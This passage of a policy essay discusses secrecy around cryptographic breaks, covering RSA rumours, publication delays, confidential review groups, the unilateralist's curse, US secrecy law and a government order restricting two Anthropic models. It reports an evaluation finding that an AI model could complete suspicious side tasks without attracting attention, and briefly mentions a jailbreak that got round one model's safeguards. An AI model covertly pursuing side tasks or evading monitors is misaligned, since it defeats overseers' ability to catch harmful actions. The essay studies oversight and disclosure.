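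People offered a similar explanation during a wave of rumours in November 2026. Business Today's *Elon Musk says AI might have cracked RSA 2048 encryption* reports that the app developer Franz Bruckhoff wrote that a leading AI laboratory had reportedly broken RSA-2048, and that legal restrictions might explain why nobody had announced it. Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Neither named the laboratory or gave evidence. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* ("OpenAI and Anthropic suspected of breaking RSA", 2026) reports that Aaronson had mentioned rumours of a fast factoring algorithm on his blog, but later crossed out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation.

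There is no sign that Bruckhoff was being dishonest. But if secrecy laws explain the silence, the silence is no longer evidence against the rumour. Acting on the rumour also had a drawback, because he advised people to replace some RSA keys with elliptic-curve ones, which a quantum computer could probably break a little sooner.

### What a challenge number can prove

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number and said it divided RSA-260, a challenge number that nobody had publicly factored. Readers could confirm this at once, but they could not tell how he had found it. He credited "good old paper and pencil", probably as a joke. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had tried random primes until one worked. That is impossible in practice, because there are about 3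 × 10^127 primes of that length.

Lu published his method six days later. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* ("RSA-260 factored, with GPUs and AI agents helping to set the new record"), he ran an established algorithm, the general number field sieve, on graphics processors, and AI agents helped write and tune the code. He estimated that the computing cost $414,000 and that his main stage was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known version.

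For those six days, the public knew that someone could factor an 862-bit number but not what resources that had taken or whether the method would work on longer keys. A new algorithm might have threatened RSA-2048, but a better implementation of an old one did not. The challenge could have exposed a false claim, but defenders still needed the attack-cost estimate to judge the risk to longer keys.

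Someone other than the claimant also has to choose the number to be factored. If its two primes are very close together, anyone can find them by searching near its square root, however long the number is. At least one announced 2,048-bit factorization used such a number.

Some attacks on RSA do not involve factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes one from September 2026. It works on "textbook" RSA, which applies the basic calculation to a message without first padding it. For a 2,048-bit key, the attack reduces the work from 2^112 operations to 2^90, a factor of about four million. The attacker must first get a device that holds the private key to process billions of chosen numbers. Nobody could demonstrate this on a challenge number, because no device holds the matching private key. A fairer test would be to decrypt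 a message that someone else encrypted with a key made for the test.

The quantum estimates can't be tested that way because nobody has the quantum computer needed. Trail of Bits showed that even a zero-knowledge proof can be forged, so outsiders still have to check the published assumptions and calculations.

### Forecasts that fall behind

Published demonstrations give analysts only a lower bound on what a laboratory can do, because it may already have done more than it has published. Ivezic says that even when laboratories published freely, they took 6 to 18 months to publish. Some analysts think Chinese laboratories are 18 to 24 months ahead of their papers, but Ivezic could not verify this.

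A constant publication delay makes forecasts late by about the length of the delay. A growing delay makes them much later. Suppose the best laboratories have 100 reliable qubits in 2026 and double the number every year, reaching about 100,000 in 2036. In 2026 they publish immediately, but by 2028 they wait a year, so the public sees the 2027 figure of 200 instead of the current figure of 400. An analyst who compares 100 with 200 concludes that doubling takes two years and forecasts 100,000 qubits for 2046, ten years late. With a longer series of results the error would be smaller, but the forecast would still be late.

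Ivezic suggests watching what laboratories cannot easily hide. A company that wants many more physical qubits has to order refrigeration equipment or lasers, hire people and put up buildings. But it can improve its software and error correction on machines it already has. For example, engineers can speed up the decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred, without buying anything that shows up in customs data. Oratomic similarly warned when it published its estimate that progress "may not be externally visible". An analyst who tracked only equipment orders would have missed Gidney's 2025 improvement.

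Official deadlines can also be informative. The NSA began moving away from elliptic curves in 2015, years before post-quantum standards existed, and Ivezic reads such decisions as hints of what officials know from classified work. They are hard to interpret, however, because officials may simply be cautious or may have chosen a date after reading the same papers as everyone else. In the second case, an analyst who treats the date as independent evidence counts the papers twice.

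The public could first learn of a working machine from a theft of bitcoins. Google's researchers allow that early machines might be "detected on the blockchain rather than announced", because anyone can see when old bitcoins with exposed public keys move. That warning would come too late for the coins' owners.

Ivezic argues that what laboratories have published can understate real capability but never overstate it. That is true of sound demonstrations, but estimates based on optimistic assumptions about hardware can overstate capability, as can test results that turn out to be wrong.

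### Caution or self-interest?

As with the GPT-4 report, readers usually can't tell whether a company is being cautious or protecting itself. In March 2026 the research organisation METR gave them some help by reading the full text of an Anthropic report and assessing the five redactions in the public version (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The Anthropic report covered the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

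METR checked how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were right. It also weighed the company's interests against the public's and considered whether the missing text affected any of its own disagreements with the report. Anthropic had made four of the redactions to protect intellectual property. METR accepted that label, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the reason. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little harm.

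Most of the redactions in a report about catastrophic risk protected Anthropic's business, as the company openly said. The redactions did not hide bad news, and the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic also left out something more important than what it redacted. It had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but it told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR made this public. The information made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published everything it shared privately, so its approval of the five redactions does not cover anything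 else the company left out.

METR has remained critical even with access to the full text. In a review of a later Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Both reviews still depended on Anthropic's willingness to share material. METR has also published redacted work of its own on an OpenAI model. Sato, who works at METR, said those redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone, but the public had to rely on METR's word for this.

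### Substitutes for publication

Researchers can restore some of what the public loses through secrecy without publishing everything at once. They can show the work to outside experts in confidence, ask an independent team to repeat it, publish a sealed commitment such as a hash, or release the full result after a delay. The table compares these options with solving a public challenge.

| Substitute | Finds errors | Exposes false claims | Keeps forecasts accurate | Reveals self-interest |
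|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | no | yes, if the attack is already feasible | partly, since it shows ability but not cost | no |
| Confidential review | many of them | yes, if the public trusts the reviewers | only if they may publish the cost | yes, if they see what is missing and why |
| Confidential replication | more than a review | yes, on the same condition | on the same condition | no |
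| Sealed commitment | once opened | once opened | only in hindsight | no |
| Delayed release | yes, but late | yes, but late | late by the length of the delay | partly, once readers see what was missing |

A commitment, such as a published hash of a withheld result, could improve later forecasts. When a laboratory reveals the result, analysts learn how long the laboratory had held it and can allow for similar delays elsewhere. But a laboratory could also publish hashes of several contradictory claims and reveal only the one that proved correct. To prevent this, it has to eventually reveal every claim it hashed.

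In November 2026, Anthropic combined confidential review with delayed publication. On 16 November, it gave its new results on lattice problems to several cryptographers in the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members include Heninger. It published the results on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, said that breaking the current standards with the new attack would take vastly more computation than with the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. It advised organisations to continue their post-quantum migration.

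Anthropic reported finding no better attack on lattices without special structure, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for schemes built on them. Ten days earlier, CIRG member Chris Peikert had asked AI laboratories to publish failed attacks and give academics access to their strongest models, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). With that access and enough computing time, outsiders could repeat a laboratory's work.

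The two-week delay did not prevent alarm. On 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's website, and some readers took it as a sign that the company was about to announce a break. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis said the group was independent and that he was not hinting at anything. The next day, hours before the results appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

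Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, which was a lot to ask of people who had been told only that a statement was coming. According to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026), the group had not said how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. A publication date and an assurance that no system in use was in danger would have revealed nothing about the method.

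### Are a few good reviewers enough?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a few qualified people will catch most errors and that thousands more readers add little. For example, the MAUD Committee improved Frisch and Peierls's estimate in secret in 1941, and CIRG assessed Anthropic's main claim within two weeks.

Arithmetic supports them too. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a particular error. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6^5, or about 8%. But reviewers from the same field tend to miss the same things. If a fifth of errors lie outside their expertise, the panel misses all of those and 8% of the rest, or about 26% in total. Adding more reviewers from that field cannot bring the figure below 20%.

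Google's zero-knowledge proof had errors of this kind. Its authors included specialists in quantum computing and Dan Boneh, a prominent Stanford cryptographer who now belongs to CIRG, but the errors were in the software, and a company that looks for software flaws found them. A confidential panel could have included such a company, but only if its organisers had foreseen where the errors would be.

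## Who should decide whether a result is published?

A panel of reviewers can only advise, so someone still has to decide whether to publish. When several groups hold the same result, any one of them can publish it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that harmful results are then published too often, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good.

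### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories have found the same quantum circuit, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges this independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the circuit is safe to publish. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. If N laboratories each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p still at 10%, that chance is 19% for two laboratories and about 88% for twenty.

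If several laboratories hold the same result and each judges correctly nine times out of ten whether to publish it, the one that most underestimates the harm still decides for all of them, because any of them can publish alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

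In their model, each group estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The unit of value is the typical size of an error. If the true value is −1, each group has about a 16% chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one of four groups publishes is about 50%. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of ten groups publishes is only about 1%. The curse therefore matters most for moderately harmful results, because groups rarely mistake a very harmful result for one worth publishing.

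Real laboratories don't judge independently, since they read the same papers and share many assumptions. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be only 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

A group that withholds a result may achieve nothing if another group publishes it. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission released extra neutrons and at first decided to tell nobody. Joliot's group published the same finding that year.

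Giving more people a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose a result would do more good than harm, but the author's employer, a funder, a journal, a committee and a government can each block it. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the result has a 41% chance of never being published. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

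### Ways to lift the curse

The groups can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. But laboratories that keep a result secret may not know who else has it, and describing it to other groups could spread the information in dispute. The groups may still disagree after a full discussion.

A group that can't talk to the others can still take their likely decisions into account. It should ask how much weight its own judgement in favour of publishing deserves if everyone else with the result has decided against it. In the ten-laboratory example, each laboratory would have to be strict enough to cut its chance of wrongly publishing from 10% to about 1%. The chance that at least one of them does so would then fall back to about 10%.

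The stricter standard also holds back useful results. Suppose the true value of publishing is 0.5, a modest benefit. A laboratory that is the only one with the result would publish it 69% of the time under the ordinary standard, but only 30% under the strict one. The strict standard makes sense only if other groups also have the result, and a laboratory usually has to guess how many do.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that members of a group keep their own opinions but follow a shared rule about when to act. Letting one member decide, chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height, would remove the bias towards publishing, though nobody is likely to accept that rule. A majority vote would work better. At least six of the ten laboratories would have to be wrong for the group to publish by mistake, and this would happen in about one in 7,000 cases if their errors were independent. If a group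 can't arrange a vote, its members can try to predict the outcome.

It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among only the laboratories that have the circuit would exclude the people who rely on the encryption. It would also exclude researchers who could have found the circuit but stopped working on it because they thought it was dangerous, so the voters would be likely to favour publication.

### Does deference suppress good research?

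Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They add that scientists once deferred far too much to authority, so the curse may have done some good by counteracting that deference. They think scientists have since become less deferential, which makes the curse more dangerous in science today.

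A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that dissenters already face plenty of pressure, including lawsuits and lost funding and promotions. It argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and that people who want a result withheld should base their case on the specific harm. The post accepts that weapons technology calls for more caution. A commenter suggests thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

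The history of DES supports the objection. In the 1970s, many of the people best able to estimate the cost of breaking it worked for the NSA or IBM. They would probably not have voted to publish, but Diffie and Hellman were right to publish their estimate.

In many fields, later checks catch an individual's mistakes. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, namely for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. The method for a new quantum attack fits this description well, since nobody can recall it after publication. Other researchers can correct a cost estimate, so it fits less well.

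### Comparing the people who could decide

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | can publish within a day | knows the method best, but may know little about attackers | nobody chose the author, who gains credit by publishing | no control over rival groups |
| Journal | weeks to months | can recruit specialist reviewers | scientists accept its role, but it doesn't answer to the people at risk | authors from any country, unless they post the paper elsewhere |
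| Voluntary committee | days to months | can combine several fields | depends on how it chooses members and whether it explains its decisions | can include any country, but binds only those who agree |
| Funder | can act before the research starts | strong in the fields it funds | public funders answer to a government | only the researchers it pays |
| State | hours to years | has secret intelligence, but may misjudge the science | has legal authority, but may want to use the attack itself | weak outside its own territory |

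Authors can decide quickly enough, but the H5N1 dispute shows that they may lack information that governments have about possible misuse. Journals can supply some of this information by consulting officials. Bostrom and colleagues think that the screening journals agreed to in 2003 may have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one group publishes a result that others would withhold. Screening by journals would do less for papers on quantum attacks, because authors usually post them online first.

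Voluntary arrangements, such as Breit's committee for fission and the NSA's review for cryptography, have worked best in small fields. CIRG, which assessed Anthropic's lattice results, only advises, so it doesn't add another veto. An international group of this kind is probably the best source of advice available to an author writing about quantum attacks. It would need to publish how it chooses its members, and it couldn't stop an author who ignored its advice.

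A funder can prevent a dangerous project from starting, but quantum research has many funders. Google pays its own researchers, and investors pay for much of the work at start-ups.

Only a state can force someone to stay silent, though its power over foreigners is limited. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries instead, because the country that worries least will allow publication. Google withheld its circuits after talking to the US government, and Schrottenloher published his in France.

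### What American law allows

The US government has several ways to restrict research, and each has large gaps.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, limited what officials could do about the H5N1 papers. It protects unclassified basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive is a policy rather than a law, so a later president can replace it. It also doesn't cover research a company pays for itself.

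The government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, as it did with Davida and Nicolai in 1978. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an order lasts up to a year and officials can renew it. But the patent office can't issue an order against someone who publishes a circuit without applying for a patent.

Under an export-control rule from September 2024, even sharing quantum knowledge with a foreign colleague in the same building can require a licence. The rule treats the sharing as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. According to Ivezic in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, officials by default refuse licences for nationals of certain countries. The rule mainly concerns quantum computers and how to make them, and it is less clear whether it covers the circuits that specify what they compute.

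A laboratory that keeps a result secret can lose its exemption from export controls, as in the H5N1 dispute. It normally needs no licence to post a circuit publicly, but it may need one to show a secret circuit to a foreign reviewer. Anyone who sets up a confidential international panel would have to solve this problem first.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits all these powers. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is protected speech. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before it appears. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline,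 and that applicants had no effective way to challenge a refusal in court.

The appeals court withdrew its decision in Bernstein's case so that more judges could rehear it. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final answer. It suggests that a broad licensing system for cryptographic papers would be hard to defend, but it doesn't rule out a narrow order with a deadline and prompt review. In 1979, a judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for six months.

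### An equities process for quantum attacks

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws that it finds or buys. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence, law-enforcement and civilian agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against its danger to the public. They consider how many people use the software and how likely an adversary is to find the flaw (r in the exposure-window model). They then decide whether to tell the software's maker, and at least once a year they reconsider each flaw they have kept secret.

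Ivezic proposes an equivalent process for quantum attacks, with published criteria and a preference for releasing whatever defenders need to decide when to migrate. He expects governments to control such results anyway, and would rather they follow predictable rules than issue sudden orders. This aim is reasonable, but the existing process would need major changes.

The current process mainly covers flaws the government already holds, but private researchers find many of the quantum attacks. The government could invite them to submit results voluntarily, as the NSA did with cryptographers in the 1980s. Compulsory submission would face the objections the judges raised in Bernstein's case. A deadline would help under either approach, because researchers would know they could publish if officials hadn't obtained a specific legal order by then.

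Officials also can't solve the problem by telling a manufacturer. They would have to decide how much to disclose, and could, for example, release the number of qubits but not the circuit. The NSA runs the secretariat of the current process, even though it has an interest in keeping some attacks secret. The agencies responsible for migration should therefore have at least as much influence over the decision as the NSA, and outside cryptographers should be able to see the reasoning.

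Some channels for reporting to the government already exist or are planned. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about security flaws. According to Ivezic, the order of 22 June on post-quantum migration will require some contractors to run programmes that report cryptographic weaknesses to the government. An equities process would add a rule about when the public learns of such weaknesses.

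### Google's consultation with Washington

Babbush and Neven write that Google "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing its estimate for elliptic curves in March 2026. They don't name an agency, or say whether officials saw the circuits or asked for changes. SecurityWeek goes further and describes the disclosure method as "developed in coordination with the US government".

Consulting officials was sensible in some ways, since they may know how close other countries are to building a suitable machine, and early notice could help them protect their own systems. Google still published the estimate, which Babbush and colleagues call "essential" for motivating defenders. People outside the American government also knew of the work in advance, including Drake, who works for the Swiss-based Ethereum Foundation.

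The arrangement is harder to accept for people in other countries. Bitcoin and Ethereum have users all over the world, but only one government is known to have had a say before publication. If American officials learned the method, their intelligence agencies gained an advantage that defenders in other countries lacked. The advantage was smaller if the officials learned only the estimate, but people in other countries can't tell which they learned.

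A French team following Google's example might reasonably ask whether to consult the US government or its own. If every team consults its own government, each country gets early warning only of its own scientists' discoveries. Researchers with colleagues in several countries may also have to decide which government's advice to follow, and Ivezic reports that some Chinese institutions hold their leading scientists' passports.

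It would be better to tell the cybersecurity agencies of several countries at the same time, or an international group that could pass on a warning. This would make a leak more likely, so the first message should include the estimate but not the circuit. Researchers should also publish which agencies they consulted, when they did so, and any changes those agencies requested. Readers could then judge how much influence a government had without learning anything about the attack.

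### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

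On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Demir's *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (2026), an unnamed source told Axios that officials had first called that afternoon and given the company 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

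The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit.

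If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models, and took a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to work with officials on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Access returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

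Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to do this. It had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis was plausible for a model's weights but much less clear for remote use, where the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and a user abroad receives only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. One user of the models filed a lawsuit on 23 June. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that Lutnick had extended laws about transferring technology to the "mere usage" of it.

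The order controlled a capability but did not restrict publication. Anthropic published its objections the same evening and later described the jailbreak in general terms. The government could reverse the order within three weeks because the models had stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. It can't impose and then lift such an order on a published paper, or on a model whose weights anyone can download. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that nobody can practically contain such a model once its developer has published it.

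Ivezic concludes that a government able to switch off an AI model in an afternoon could also forbid a quantum laboratory from publishing a result. He underrates the legal difference, because the First Amendment and the export rules protect a paper much more strongly than a commercial service. He may still be right in practice. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed within hours because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. A start-up that needs government licences or contracts might withhold a paper after a phone call, without any court considering the case.

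The order also shows why it matters who decides. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its technology. Critics could therefore suspect that the government was punishing the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with independent assessments and protection against political favouritism.

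If companies rent out quantum computers through the cloud, a government could require them to check their customers and refuse to run attacks on encryption. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments regulate who may use a quantum computer to recover abandoned bitcoins, much as they regulate the salvage of sunken treasure. Such rules would let researchers publish more, because an attacker can do little with a published circuit without access to a quantum computer, but they wouldn't stop a foreign government that has built its own machine.
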